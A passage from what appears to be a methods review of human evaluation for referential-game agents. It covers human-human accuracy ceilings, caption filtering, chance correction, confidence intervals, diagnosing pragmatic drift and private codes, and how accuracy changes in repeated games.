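Of the greedy captioner's 19-point gap, 16 points reflect what it could not see, and it was only 3 points behind people who had the same information. The noisy-channel reranker appears to beat people if the evaluator uses the lower ceiling, but that comparison is unfair because the reranker saw a picture that the human speakers did not. An agent's ceiling should come from human speakers who see what the agent sees, so a study that mixes both kinds of agent needs both ceilings.

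Even the 81% is probably a little low for a speaker who can't see the distractor, because the rules required speakers to choose a caption at random. A person free to choose might avoid a vague caption such as "Mike is outside" and send the most detailed one.

Gupta and colleagues measured human-human accuracy only with speakers who captioned the target without seeing the distractors. This is a fair reference for their agents, which didn't see the distractors either, but two people could do better with the same ten photographs if the speaker saw them all. For example, a speaker who saw that another photograph also showed roller-skaters could mention the white car straight away.

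Human-human accuracy also depends on the speaker's working conditions. In the word game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain obvious clues. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), people guessed the word 95% of the time when the describer spoke without preparation and could adjust the description on the spot, and 85% when the describer had time to think and then wrote it down. The language models in the study also wrote their descriptions, so the ceiling for them is 85%. Both figures come from small sets of cards.

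Conversation does not always make such a difference. In the older tangram games, listeners who talked with the speaker were 80% accurate in the first round, and those who stayed silent were 77% accurate, which is not a significant difference. But if listeners mostly spoke up when a description was unclear, this comparison would understate how much talking helped them.

An evaluator with enough participants can also measure a second, more demanding ceiling. Several people describe each target with the distractors in view. The evaluator uses one group of listeners to find the description that works best, then measures a second group's accuracy with it. The second group is necessary because a description can do best with the first group partly by luck.

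### How filters change the ceiling

Researchers often remove human messages that look careless. If they choose which messages to remove based on the results of the games, they also change the human-human accuracy that agents are compared against.

Gupta and colleagues had five other participants play a game with each human caption. They kept the caption only if at least four of the five games had the same result. This removes captions on which listeners disagree, which tend to be ambiguous.

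Suppose 80% of human captions are clear, so a listener picks the right image with probability 0.95. The other 20% are ambiguous, and the listener picks the right image with probability 0.5. The real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. Five games with an ambiguous caption are like five coin tosses, and 12 of the 32 possible outcomes have at least four results the same.

| | Clear captions | Ambiguous captions |
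|---|---|---|
| Share before the filter | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of passing the filter | 97.7% | 37.5% |
| Share after the filter | 91.2% | 8.8% |

Accuracy in the games that remain is 0.92. New listeners would score 0.91 on the surviving captions, because some of those captions passed the filter partly by luck. If an agent wrote the same mixture of clear and ambiguous captions as people do, but its captions weren't filtered, it would score 0.86. It would appear to be 6 points worse than people, although it communicates just as well.

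The filter can keep misleading captions. If a speaker calls a fox a dog and one of the distractors shows a dog, nearly all listeners will choose the dog. The five games then have the same result, so the caption stays in. The filter therefore raises human-human accuracy when human errors come mainly from ambiguity, but hardly changes it when they come from misleading captions.

In *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019) removed both kinds by keeping a description of a colour only if at least two of three listeners had picked the right colour. In the example above, this rule would raise accuracy from 0.86 to 0.93 in the games used for the selection and to 0.90 with new listeners. The rule suited their study because they wanted a set of good descriptions for testing automatic scores. It would be a bad way to measure a ceiling because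 it selects captions based on their success.

Gupta and colleagues applied a second filter based on BLEU, comparing each participant's caption with the one in the dataset and using a threshold of 30. This should catch people who typed nonsense, but it can also reject a good caption that uses different words or mentions a different part of the scene. Such rejections are especially likely with only one reference caption, and Gupta and colleagues used one per image, selected at random. Newman and colleagues found that BLEU and three similar scores tracked the quality of descriptions less closely than scores based on whether a listener could find the target.

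By this standard, many of the agents' captions might have failed too. Even the growing population averaged only 29.3, although an average over a test set is not directly comparable with a threshold for single captions.

The two filters affect some comparisons more than others:

- **Agent speakers against the ceiling.** The agreement filter probably makes the gap too large, because only the human captions went through it.
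- **Agent listeners against the ceiling.** The bias could go either way if both kinds of listener received the same filtered captions. The agreement filter favours people, since it selected captions by how people responded to them. The BLEU filter favours the agents, which had learned from captions like the ones that survived.
- **Agent speakers against each other.** The ranking is safe, because every gap uses the same ceiling.

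The claim that the growing population had the smallest gap therefore still holds, at least for speakers, but the size of that gap is less reliable. Gupta and colleagues also show the ceiling only as a black line across their bar charts and don't give its value in the text.

Excluding people is safer than excluding captions. Dessì and colleagues added five easy control questions to every 100 and dropped anyone who failed more than one. The evaluator can use a separate set of games to identify images so similar that nobody can tell them apart, then remove them for both people and agents. Publishing the ceiling with and without exclusions shows readers how much the exclusions change it.

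### Correcting for chance

If people score 70% and guessing gives 50%, an agent with a ceiling gap of 20 points does no better than chance. The same gap is much less serious if people score 95% and guessing gives 10%.

A simple model of the listener leads to a correction. Suppose the listener knows the target with probability k and otherwise guesses evenly among the candidates, with chance level c. Accuracy is then

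A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing the k for agent speakers by the k for human speakers cancels 1 − c:

chance-corrected score = (A(a,h) − c) / (A(h,h) − c)

The score is 0 for an agent whose partners do no better than guessing and 1 for an agent that matches the ceiling. A negative score means that the messages steer people away from the target. For the noisy-channel reranker, the score is (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.97 − 0.50) = 0.77. Dividing 0.86 by 0.97 would give 0.89, which overstates the agent's performance because it credits the agent for lucky guesses.

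The next table applies the formula to several games. The tangram score covers both roles.

| Game and agent | Chance | Human pairs | People with the agent | Ceiling gap | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Scenes, greedy captioner | 50% | 97% | 78% | 19 | 0.60 |
| Abstract Scenes, noisy-channel reranker | 50% | 97% | 86% | 11 | 0.77 |
| Tangrams, GPT-5, first block | 10% | 81% | 54% | 27 | 0.62 |
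| Baskets, GPT-5.2 describes, first round | 6% | 80% | 85% | −5 | 1.07 |
| Web images, finetuned captioner | 10% | 43% | 48% | −5 | 1.15 |

GPT-5's gap in the tangram game is 8 points larger than the greedy captioner's, but their corrected scores are almost the same. Each agent achieved about 60% of a human speaker's improvement over guessing.

The correction assumes that listeners either know the answer or have no idea, which is rarely exactly true. If a caption rules out eight of ten images, the listener has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, which the formula counts as knowing the answer 44% of the time. The corrected score is acceptable as a convention for comparing games, but it shouldn't be taken literally.

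The score also becomes unstable when people barely beat chance. If human-human accuracy is 55% and chance is 50%, one extra percentage point of accuracy with the agent raises the score by 0.20. A game like that is too hard to be a useful test, with or without a correction.

Some games have no obvious chance level. In Wright and Suhr's task, people click anywhere on a photograph, so the chance of hitting the target depends on its size. Their distance measure uses the untrained model's accuracy as the zero point instead of chance. On that scale, the most accurate speaker covered (86.0 − 75.2) / (92.5 − 75.2) = 62% of the distance to the human score. This figure can't go in the table above because it would change with a different starting model.

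### How many human games the ceiling needs

Lazaridou and colleagues report 50 rounds for each human-human condition and 400 judgements for each agent. With only 50 rounds, chance can greatly affect the measured accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.97 over 50 rounds, the usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 0.92 to 1.02, although accuracy can't exceed 1.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few*, explain why this happens. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages follow a bell curve when there is enough data. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

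[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 50 rounds at 0.97, this gives an interval of 0.88 to 0.99. For 400 games at 0.86, the noisy-channel reranker's score, it gives 0.82 to 0.89. The gap is 11 points, and Newcombe's method, a standard way to combine two intervals into one for their difference, gives a range of about 1 to 15 points. The reranker is probably worse than a well-informed person, but the data don't show whether it is slightly or much worse. Uncertainty about the ceiling alone means that its chance-corrected score of 0.77 could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.95.

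The count of 50 rounds is puzzling because accuracy over 50 rounds moves in steps of two percentage points, so it cannot be 97% or 81%. All four human scores would fit 100 judgements, for instance if two people judged every round, but the paper does not explain this. With 100 independent judgements, the interval for the ceiling would be 0.92 to 0.99. Raw counts, such as 97 out of 100, would have shown how many judgements were made.

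The ceiling should be measured with more games than is usual, because its error affects every agent's gap. In this example, it accounts for about two thirds of the variance of the gap. When k agents are compared with one ceiling and the total number of games is fixed, the gaps are most precise on average if the ceiling gets about √k times as many games as each agent. This assumes that accuracy varies to a similar extent for the ceiling and each agent. For six agents, the ratio is about 2.4. Gupta and colleagues compared six methods but used 1,000 games for each agent speaker and only 400 for the ceiling.

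The number of games needed to detect the gap rises steeply as the gap gets smaller. The figures in the next table are based on a ceiling of 90%, equal numbers of human-human and agent-human games, independent results and an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| True accuracy with the agent | Ceiling gap | Games needed for each pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | about 60 |
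| 80% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 85% | 5 points | about 680 |
| 87% | 3 points | about 1,770 |

A study with 50 human-human games can therefore show that an agent is far less accurate than people, but not that it matches them, because it can't distinguish a small difference from none.

### Repeated images and repeated people

The calculations so far treat every game as independent, but one person plays many games and one image appears in several. A careless listener lowers the score in all of their games, and an unclear photograph lowers it for everyone who sees it. As a result, 400 such games contain less information than 400 games with different people and images.

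Suppose that 20 listeners play 20 games each and the results of any two games by the same listener have a correlation of 0.05. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.05) = 1.40. For an accuracy of 0.86, the margin of error rises from 3.4 to 4.7 points. The increase can be much larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions share one passage.

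Zeng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by calculating an accuracy for each pair of players and then averaging over pairs. Their human-human score is therefore an average of 32 pair accuracies, rather than of the 384 individual basket placements. But every pair saw the same baskets, so the intervals estimate how much the result might change with other people, not with other baskets.

A mixed-effects model handles people and images together. For each game, it estimates the probability p of a correct choice:

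log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × (1 if the agent speaks, 0 if a person speaks) + image + speaker + listener

The terms for image, speaker and listener are adjustments, positive for an easy image or a skilled player and negative for a hard image or a weak player. The number b is the difference between agent and human speakers after these adjustments. It is in log-odds, so the evaluator has to convert the model's predictions back into accuracies to get a gap in percentage points. The evaluator can estimate how much an agent would vary if it were trained again with another seed only if the study includes several training runs. Wright and Suhr trained each of their systems three times and averaged the results.

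Clustered resampling is an alternative that works directly with accuracies:

1. Draw as many images as the study used, at random and with replacement, so some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the people in the same way.
3. Keep the games that combine these images and people, and count a game more than once if its image or player came up more than once.
4. Calculate A(h,h), A(a,h) and the gap from these games.
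5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

Both methods need enough people as well as enough games. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data, and that Miller's correction for groups does not fix this. With only ten listeners, a Bayesian version of the mixed-effects model is better.

Using the same images for human and agent speakers makes the gap more precise without requiring more trials. An image that is hard with a human caption is usually hard with an agent's caption too, so some of the random variation from the choice of images cancels out. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r across images and similar variances, the variance of the gap falls by a proportion r. This could change the conclusion for the web images, where Dessì and colleagues used the same 500 sets for all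 three kinds of caption. Leaving aside the repeated participants, a correlation above about 0.4 would be enough for the confidence interval around the finetuned captions' 4.8-point lead to exclude zero. We can't calculate the correlation from the published averages.

Adding images is usually better than having more people judge the same ones. If the difficulty of captions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, as it is for the questions in Miller's example, 400 images with one listener each give a standard error of 2.5 points, while 80 images with five listeners each give 3.8 points for the same number of judgements. Extra listeners average out individual mistakes, but they don't show how people would do with other images.

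Combining the answers of several listeners per image can also change what the score means. Under Wright and Suhr's two-out-of-three rule, if each person has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Their ceiling of 92.5% is therefore probably higher than a single listener's accuracy, and an evaluator should not compare it with an agent's score from single judgements.

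Readers can redo any of these calculations if the evaluator publishes one row per game, with the image, the speaker, the listener, the message and the result. Bowyer and colleagues provide code for their Bayesian intervals, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates paired and clustered intervals from tables of individual results.

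## Finding out how much of the gap is pragmatic drift

Even a precisely measured gap doesn't explain why people do worse with an agent than with each other. The agent may misread the picture, write poor English, ignore the distractors, or share a private code with its training partner. Only the last of these is pragmatic drift. The others need different fixes, so an evaluator should find out which cause is responsible before anyone retrains the agent.

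### Four causes and how to test for them

Gupta and colleagues published some of their agents' mistakes, including a photo of a bear that the speaker described as a black dog. They blame imperfect vision, which is plausible, but the caption alone can't prove it. The speaker had a vocabulary of only 100 words, which may not have included "bear". It could also have learned to use "dog" for bears while playing with other agents, which would be drift.

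Three checks would separate these explanations. The evaluator can look for "bear" in the speaker's vocabulary. They can also caption the same photo with the speaker as it was before the games, since a mistake it already made then can't have come from playing. Finally, they can train a simple classifier to tell bears from dogs using only the output of the agent's image network. If the classifier fails, the speaker probably never had the information.

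To measure how much such mistakes lower accuracy, the evaluator can correct the wrong nouns and give the corrected captions to new listeners. If accuracy over all captions rises by 6 points, wrong nouns account for 6 points of the gap, whatever caused the errors.

Another of the published mistakes looks more like weak language. The photo shows a young man in a shirt and tie with a lacrosse stick and a bag, and the speaker wrote "A group of people standing with bags, tie, and bottle". Gupta and colleagues think the speaker tried to list every object it detected, and that objects outside its vocabulary cause it to make errors. A fair test would have people write captions with the same 100 words and length limit. If their listeners do little better than the agent's, the vocabulary explains most of the gap.

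Finetuning on a small amount of human data can also show whether an agent lacks an ability or just a habit. Wright and Suhr finetuned their base model on about 88 human descriptions. Its accuracy with a machine listener rose from 46% to 60%, and its descriptions shrank from 16 words to 3. That is too little data to teach a model to recognise objects, so it must already have recognised most of them. With a large language model, an evaluator can try a different prompt before finetuning.

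We can test whether an agent ignores the distractors by keeping its message and changing the distractors. If people find the target easily among unrelated pictures but not among similar ones, the message is correct but not specific enough. Wright and Suhr's results show this pattern, although they didn't replay the same messages with different distractors. They compared photographs containing several objects that resemble the target with photographs containing a single prominent object.

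| Descriptions written by | Similar objects present | Single prominent object |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Base model | 62.8% | 88.3% |
| Model rewarded when a machine listener finds the object | 74.7% | 92.0% |

The base model scores 22 points below human-human accuracy when the photograph contains objects similar to the target, but only 5 points below when it doesn't. Poor vision or bad grammar should lower accuracy in both kinds of photograph, so the main problem is probably that the model doesn't mention what sets the target apart. Training with reward cut the 22-point gap to 10 points.

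To detect a private code, the evaluator needs two equally skilled listeners, only one of which has information about the code. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* describes such a comparison, in which a GPT-4o speaker invented a concise language for a set of pictures. One GPT-4o listener had information about the special language, and another read the messages as ordinary English. The second listener's accuracy was about 10 to 15 points lower for flags and 30 to 40 points lower for computer-generated scenes of geometric shapes. Both listeners had the same vision, so the difference must come from the information about the code.

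For agents that learn by playing, a copy of the listener from before joint training can replace the uninformed listener. Suppose the trained listener gets 90% right with the agent's messages and the old copy gets 70%, while with human captions they get 80% and 75%. Training has made the listener 5 points better in general and 20 points better with this speaker, so about 15 points come from learning this speaker's habits. For example, the listener could have learned that "dog" can mean a bear, in which case a simple vision error has become part of a private code.

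The way people receive the messages can also cause a gap that looks like a private code. One of Wright and Suhr's speakers put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word. People heard the descriptions through a speech synthesiser, which the spaces could disrupt. They asked to see the text in 9% of that speaker's trials, compared with 5% of the base model's. Some speakers also mentioned the red box that marked the target in their own view, which didn't help the listener. Showing people the text and deleting mentions of the box would reveal how much these problems add to the gap.

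### What the automatic scores measure

Reading every message takes time, so Lazaridou and colleagues tried to detect drift with automatic scores. The structural score, log p(m), is the log probability of the message m according to a language model that doesn't see the picture:

log p(m) = Σ log p(word | earlier words)

An ordinary sentence scores not far below zero, and gibberish scores much lower. Because the score is a sum over words, long messages score lower even when they are normal. An evaluator comparing speakers whose messages differ in length should divide each message's score by its number of words.

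The semantic score, log p(m|i), is the same sum computed with a captioning model that is also given the target picture i. It should fall when a message is good English but doesn't fit the picture. Lazaridou and colleagues also measured how much each message overlaps with the human captions of the target, both in single words (excluding common ones like "the") and in three-word sequences.

The last column below gives people's accuracy on the difficult test set for comparison.

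| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m\|i) | Single-word overlap | Three-word overlap | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy captioner | −8.6 | −7.7 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 78% |
| Reward finetuning, no KL term | −442.0 | −279.6 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 62% |
| Reward finetuning, with KL term | −11.8 | −10.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 69% |
| Captioning and game learned together, low weight on captioning | −18.1 | −19.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 71% |
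| PoE reranker, unregularised | −10.2 | −8.8 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 81% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | −10.0 | −8.6 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 86% |

The scores detect broken English well. The speaker that kept repeating "camping" scored −442. But one score isn't enough. The speaker that learned captioning and the game together has the highest single-word overlap in the table, yet one of its messages was "mike is jenny on the the tent". The words fit the picture but the sentence makes no sense, which the low three-word overlap reflects.

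Log p(m) and log p(m|i) are much worse at ranking speakers whose English is sound. The captioner scores best on both, but people do 8 points better with the noisy-channel reranker. The captioner writes whatever is most probable, and both scores are higher for probable messages. The detail that separates two similar pictures is often less probable, so a speaker that mentions it can score lower even though the detail helps the listener pick the right picture.

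Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict success for individual messages. For each of nine speakers, they compared the messages that people interpreted correctly with those that people got wrong. Single-word overlap differed significantly between the two groups for six speakers, three-word overlap for five, and log p(m) for three. The semantic score, log p(m|i), did not differ significantly for any speaker. None of the four scores predicted success for the noisy-channel reranker, the speaker that people understood best.

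These scores can't detect pragmatic drift because they don't depend on the distractor or on what a listener would do with the message. A human caption that is true of both pictures gets a perfect overlap score and a normal probability. BLEU has the same weakness, which is why Gupta and colleagues turned to games with people. Fried and colleagues argue more generally that comparing a text with human-written references can't show whether people will understand it. They recommend testing with people whenever possible, and otherwise with a listener model unlike the system being tested.

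The captioning model could provide a more useful score if it also looked at the distractor. With two pictures, the probability that a literal reader would choose the target t over the distractor d is

P(t | m) = p(m | t) / [p(m | t) + p(m | d)]

If the captioning model assigns a message the same probability for both pictures, the score is 0.5, and the message doesn't help the model tell them apart. An evaluator can use the score to pick out suspicious rounds, where it is near 0.5 but the training partner is usually right. A person still has to check those rounds, because the captioning model may have missed a visible difference.

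Two methods from 2026 test for shifted meanings more directly. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a protocol that tests agents on shared events and approves a term only if their disagreement about it stays within a limit. Repeating the test later shows whether meanings have drifted. An evaluator could do the same with a person and an agent by showing both of them 100 pictures and having each decide whether "tree" applies. This would expose a speaker that uses "tree" for the ground, but not one that uses ordinary words to send an extra hint.

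*EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) generates images from agents' invented messages to see what visual information the messages carry. Its agents choose among 128 pictures using messages of eight symbols. If a message about a hat kept producing dark pictures, that would suggest the message also encodes brightness, though the image generator could itself be biased toward dark pictures.

### Drift with nothing but true human captions

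The clearest evidence that pragmatic drift can occur alone comes from an experiment in which Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker send only human captions of the target. Every message was fluent and true, which rules out structural and semantic drift. The joint reward first trained only the reranker, then the speaker's image network as well, and finally both agents' image networks. Across these three settings, the joint listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 92% to 96%, while people's accuracy fell from 92% to 90% to 88%.

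A private code can develop even when the speaker can't change the captions' wording, because the choice of caption is itself a signal. A speaker with five captions to choose from can convey up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and one bit is enough to pick one of two pictures. Suppose Mike and Jenny appear in both pictures, and the agents settle on captions about Mike for the darker picture and captions about Jenny for the brighter one. The listener agent will always be right, but a person who reads a caption that fits both pictures can only guess.

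This probably explains "Mike has a hat". To find out whether the caption stood for a yellow hat or a darker picture, an evaluator could swap the hats' colours in one test and the pictures' brightness in another, and see which swap changes the listener's choice. The pictures are artificial scenes, so these edits should be easy.

The self-play gap grew by 12 points, 8 because the joint listener improved and 4 because people did worse. The 8 points may not all come from a private code, because training the listener's image network on the game could also make it better at distinguishing images. Testing the listener on randomly chosen human captions would show how much of the improvement was general.

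The 4-point decline is the part that matters to people, but it is less certain. If each human score comes from 400 judgements, the 95% interval for the decline runs from about 0 to 8 points. The steady fall across the three versions makes a real decline more likely. Still, people were right 88% of the time with the version that had drifted most, more often than with any speaker that wrote its own captions, so an agent that starts from a high enough level can drift and still be a good partner.

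### Measure before and after the games

Drift is a change, so the evaluator needs to measure people's accuracy before the agents start learning from each other. Let A(before,h) be people's accuracy with the speaker at that point, and A(after,h) their accuracy with it afterwards. The growth of the ceiling gap is

[A(h,h) − A(after,h)] − [A(h,h) − A(before,h)] = A(before,h) − A(after,h)

The human-human ceiling A(h,h) cancels out, along with any error in it, so the problems with filtered captions and too few human-human games don't affect this measure.

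The greedy captioner can serve as the "before" version in the 2020 experiment, with an accuracy of 0.78:

| Speaker after learning from reward | People | Change from 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward finetuning, no KL term | 0.62 | loss of 0.16 |
| Reward finetuning, with KL term | 0.69 | loss of 0.09 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | gain of 0.08 |

With 400 judgements per speaker, each change has a standard error of about 0.03, so all three are probably real. The KL term prevented a little under half of the loss. All three speakers have a positive ceiling gap, but only the first two made communication with people worse. The reranker's gap to its ceiling of 0.97 shows only that it could gain another 11 points.

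The ceiling cancels only if it is the same before and after the change. It is the same for reward finetuning, because neither the captioner nor the finetuned speaker is given the distractor. The noisy-channel reranker is given the distractor, and it is 11 points behind people with the same information, while the captioner is only 3 points behind, so the reranker is further from making full use of its input. It is still more helpful to listeners, and the 8-point gain is the relevant number for a designer who wants to know whether the change helped people.

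A loss of accuracy can have causes other than pragmatic drift. To estimate how much of the loss is due to drift, the evaluator can have people sort a sample of messages from before and after training. The example below uses invented numbers for a game with two pictures.

| Kind of message | Share before | Share after | People choose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or false | 10% | 15% | 40% |
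| True of both pictures | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| True only of the target | 60% | 35% | 95% |

People's accuracy falls from 76% to about 64%. The extra unreadable or false messages lower it by 2.75 points (5% × 0.55), and the extra messages that fit both pictures lower it by 9 points (20% × 0.45). Whether those 9 points are pragmatic drift depends on how accurately the training partner interprets messages that fit both pictures. If it gets about 90% of them right, the agents have probably given these messages a private meaning. If it gets only half of them right, the speaker has just become vaguer.

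Wright and Suhr's results include what looks like a case of vagueness. One speaker was rewarded only for the words up to the point where a machine listener first located the target. Its descriptions, such as "Man", averaged two words, and people's accuracy fell from 75.2% with the base model to 66.8%. In photographs with a single prominent object, people did equally well with both speakers, at 88.3%. With similar objects present, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 52.0%, since "Man" is clear only when there is one man in the photo. Less than 1% of the time, the same speaker gave coordinates instead of a description, which is closer to a private code.

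Running games with people at every checkpoint is expensive, and some studies use a model listener instead. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini after it performed similarly to people in a pilot. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) reports that speakers designed to help a model listener identify birds also helped people, although the test covered only five species.

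That agreement can fail to hold when the speaker changes. The two-word speaker's accuracy rose slightly, from 45.7% to 46.2%, with a machine listener that had taken no part in its training, but fell by more than 8 points with people. An evaluator who relied on that machine listener would have missed the drop, so the final comparison should be with people.

### Compare with a control and with sibling runs

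A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the reward caused the change, because any extra training might have had the same effect. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) addressed this by comparing two groups of small language models that write out their reasoning before answering maths questions. One group was trained with a reward for correct answers, and the control group was trained to imitate worked solutions. Because one method often produced more accurate models, they also compared versions with similar accuracy.

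They then gave other models part of the written reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the first model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This measures whether a reader can follow the text, separately from whether the text is right.

The readers were three outside models and, in a second test, sibling models trained by the same method with different seeds. For two of the three model families, both kinds of reader understood the reward-trained models' text less well than the controls' text. This suggests that each run drifted differently. If siblings had understood the text and outsiders had not, habits shared across runs would have been the better explanation.

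These methods also apply to referential games. The control is a speaker that gets the same amount of extra training on human captions but no reward from games. The sibling test is ordinary cross-play. To separate understanding from correctness, the evaluator can count how often a person and the training partner choose the same picture, right or wrong. If the speaker calls a bear a dog and both listeners choose a photo of a dog, they understood the caption in the same way and the speaker made the mistake. If the person chooses the dog and the partner chooses the bear, the agents have a private meaning for "dog".

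### When there is no earlier version to compare with

The before-and-after measure doesn't work for an agent that learns a code from scratch, because people could never understand any version of it. In the 2020 experiment, people were right 50% of the time with the emergent-code speaker, the same as they would have scored before it was trained, so the formula gives a loss of zero for the least understandable speaker in the study. Only the 47-point gap to the human ceiling shows how badly it communicates.

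The same applies when an evaluator tests a finished model and can't get an earlier version. The human ceiling is then the only available reference, though it can't show whether the model has drifted.

### From scores to a likely cause

An evaluator can work through the possible causes in this order:

1. Compare people's accuracy with the agent to a ceiling from human speakers who have the same view and the same vocabulary. If the gap disappears, the agent's main problem was its lack of information or words.
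2. Have people check a sample of messages against the target. If many are unreadable or false, look at messages from before the games. Old errors point to weak vision or language, and new ones to structural or semantic drift.
3. If most messages are readable and true, replay them with unrelated distractors. If people now reach the ceiling for those easier rounds, the messages aren't specific enough.
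4. Test the training partner on the unspecific messages. If it does about as well as people, the speaker is probably just vague. If it does much better, test a copy of the listener from before joint training. A private code is likely if the old copy does no better than people and the trained listener's advantage is much smaller with human captions.
5. Compare people's accuracy before and after the games. If there is a private code and people's accuracy has fallen more than it did with the control, the agent has harmful pragmatic drift. If people's accuracy has held steady, the code isn't hurting them yet, but the designer should test again after any further joint training.

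## Repeated games with the same partner

A first-round score measures how well an agent does with a stranger, but not how well it does after several rounds with the same person. Two people get much better at a referential game as they play together, so an agent that matches human pairs in the first round can be far behind by the fourth. To measure this gap, an evaluator has to keep each pair together and let the partners learn each other's habits, which a test of first meetings is designed to prevent.

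### How much people improve

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace the finding to experiments from the 1960s in which people described unfamiliar patterns to each other over the telephone. Partners needed fewer words as they went on because they could refer to descriptions they had already agreed on.

Recent studies find large gains in accuracy too. *TRACE* (2026) reports that in a 2025 tangram study by Zhao and Conwell, human pairs' accuracy rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) replaced English with invented words, such as "watopo", for groups of coloured shapes. Players learned the words, then used them to pick out one group from four.

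| Game | Rounds | Human pairs, first round | Human pairs, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams, Jones and colleagues | 5 | 81% | 93% |
| Tangrams, reported in *TRACE* | 6 | 78% | 96% |
| Baskets, Zeng and colleagues | 4 | 80% | over 90% |
| Invented words, Kouwenhoven and colleagues | 4 | 52% | 80% |

The human-human ceiling therefore needs a separate value for each round. An agent that scored 80% in every block of the first tangram game would be 1 percentage point below people at the start and 13 points below them at the end.

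Some of this improvement could come from practice, since players also get used to the task and the pictures. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, separated practice from agreement in games between 151 pairs of people. Each pair saw ten tangrams. Five were targets in all five blocks, and the other five were targets only once each. A figure that first came up in the last block was not nearly as easy as one the partners had already discussed four times. In the statistical model, accuracy rose and message length fell less than a fifth as steeply for the once-only figures as for the repeated ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from having talked about the particular figure.

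An evaluator can use the same design with an agent. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on repeated targets and from 60% to 70% on targets that appear once. Then only 10 of the 20 points gained on repeated targets come from what the partners have worked out about specific pictures.

Ji and colleagues also had the players describe other tangrams before and after the game. Partners' descriptions became slightly more alike, even for figures they had never discussed, and the effect was stronger the more a figure resembled one from the game. A fresh first-round score therefore requires a new partner as well as new pictures.

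### What to record in each round

Two pairs can reach the same accuracy in very different ways, as the tangram game of Jones and colleagues shows. The evaluator should therefore also record description length and how many words carry over from one round to the next. In this table, word overlap is measured between each description and the previous one of the same figure.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Word overlap |
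|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | in between → about 30 | 0.23 → 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | highest throughout, about twice the human figure by the end |

The GPT-5 pairs ended with the best accuracy and the highest overlap, but their descriptions were still more than nine times as long as those of the human pairs, who could replace a detailed description with a short name.

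Overlap is hard to interpret because studies calculate it differently. Jones and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of different words two descriptions share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Zeng and colleagues divided the number of shared words by the length of the newer description, which gives the proportion of its words that are reused. Vaduguru and colleagues used a word novelty rate, which is the number of words that must be inserted or replaced to turn the old description into the new one, not counting deletions, divided by the length of the old description.

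The next table applies all three to an invented example. The first description of a figure is "skater leaning left, arm raised", which has five content words, and each row gives a possible second description.

| Second description | Jaccard index | Proportion reused | Word novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| skater leaning left, arm raised | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| skater leaning | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
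| skater leaning left, arm raised, tiny foot | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| flamingo kicking | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The second row shows what people typically do when they agree on a name, and the Jaccard index scores it lower than repeating everything and adding more. This puts human pairs at a disadvantage in the tangram study, because they kept shortening their descriptions and the GPT-5 pairs hardly did. The novelty rate gives the same score to a speaker who keeps every old word and one who keeps none, because the second speaker's message is short. The proportion reused avoids both problems, as long as the evaluator also reports message length.

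If the players can chat, the evaluator should count both partners' words and turns. A describer may be brief only because the other player asks all the questions. The evaluator should also compare the same pairs in the first and last rounds, because dropouts can raise average accuracy even if nobody improves. Averaging each pair's change avoids this, but still leaves out the pairs that dropped out.

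### Why mixed pairs stay behind

Over the tangram game, the ceiling gap shrank from 27 to about 23 points and the self-play gap grew from 2 to about 29. Human pairs started near the top and had less room to improve, so the smaller ceiling gap does not by itself show that mixed pairs were catching up. Human pairs eliminated about 63% of their errors, going from 19% wrong to 7%, while mixed pairs eliminated only about 35%, going from 46% to 30%. After correction for chance, mixed pairs' score rose from 62% to 72% of the human score.

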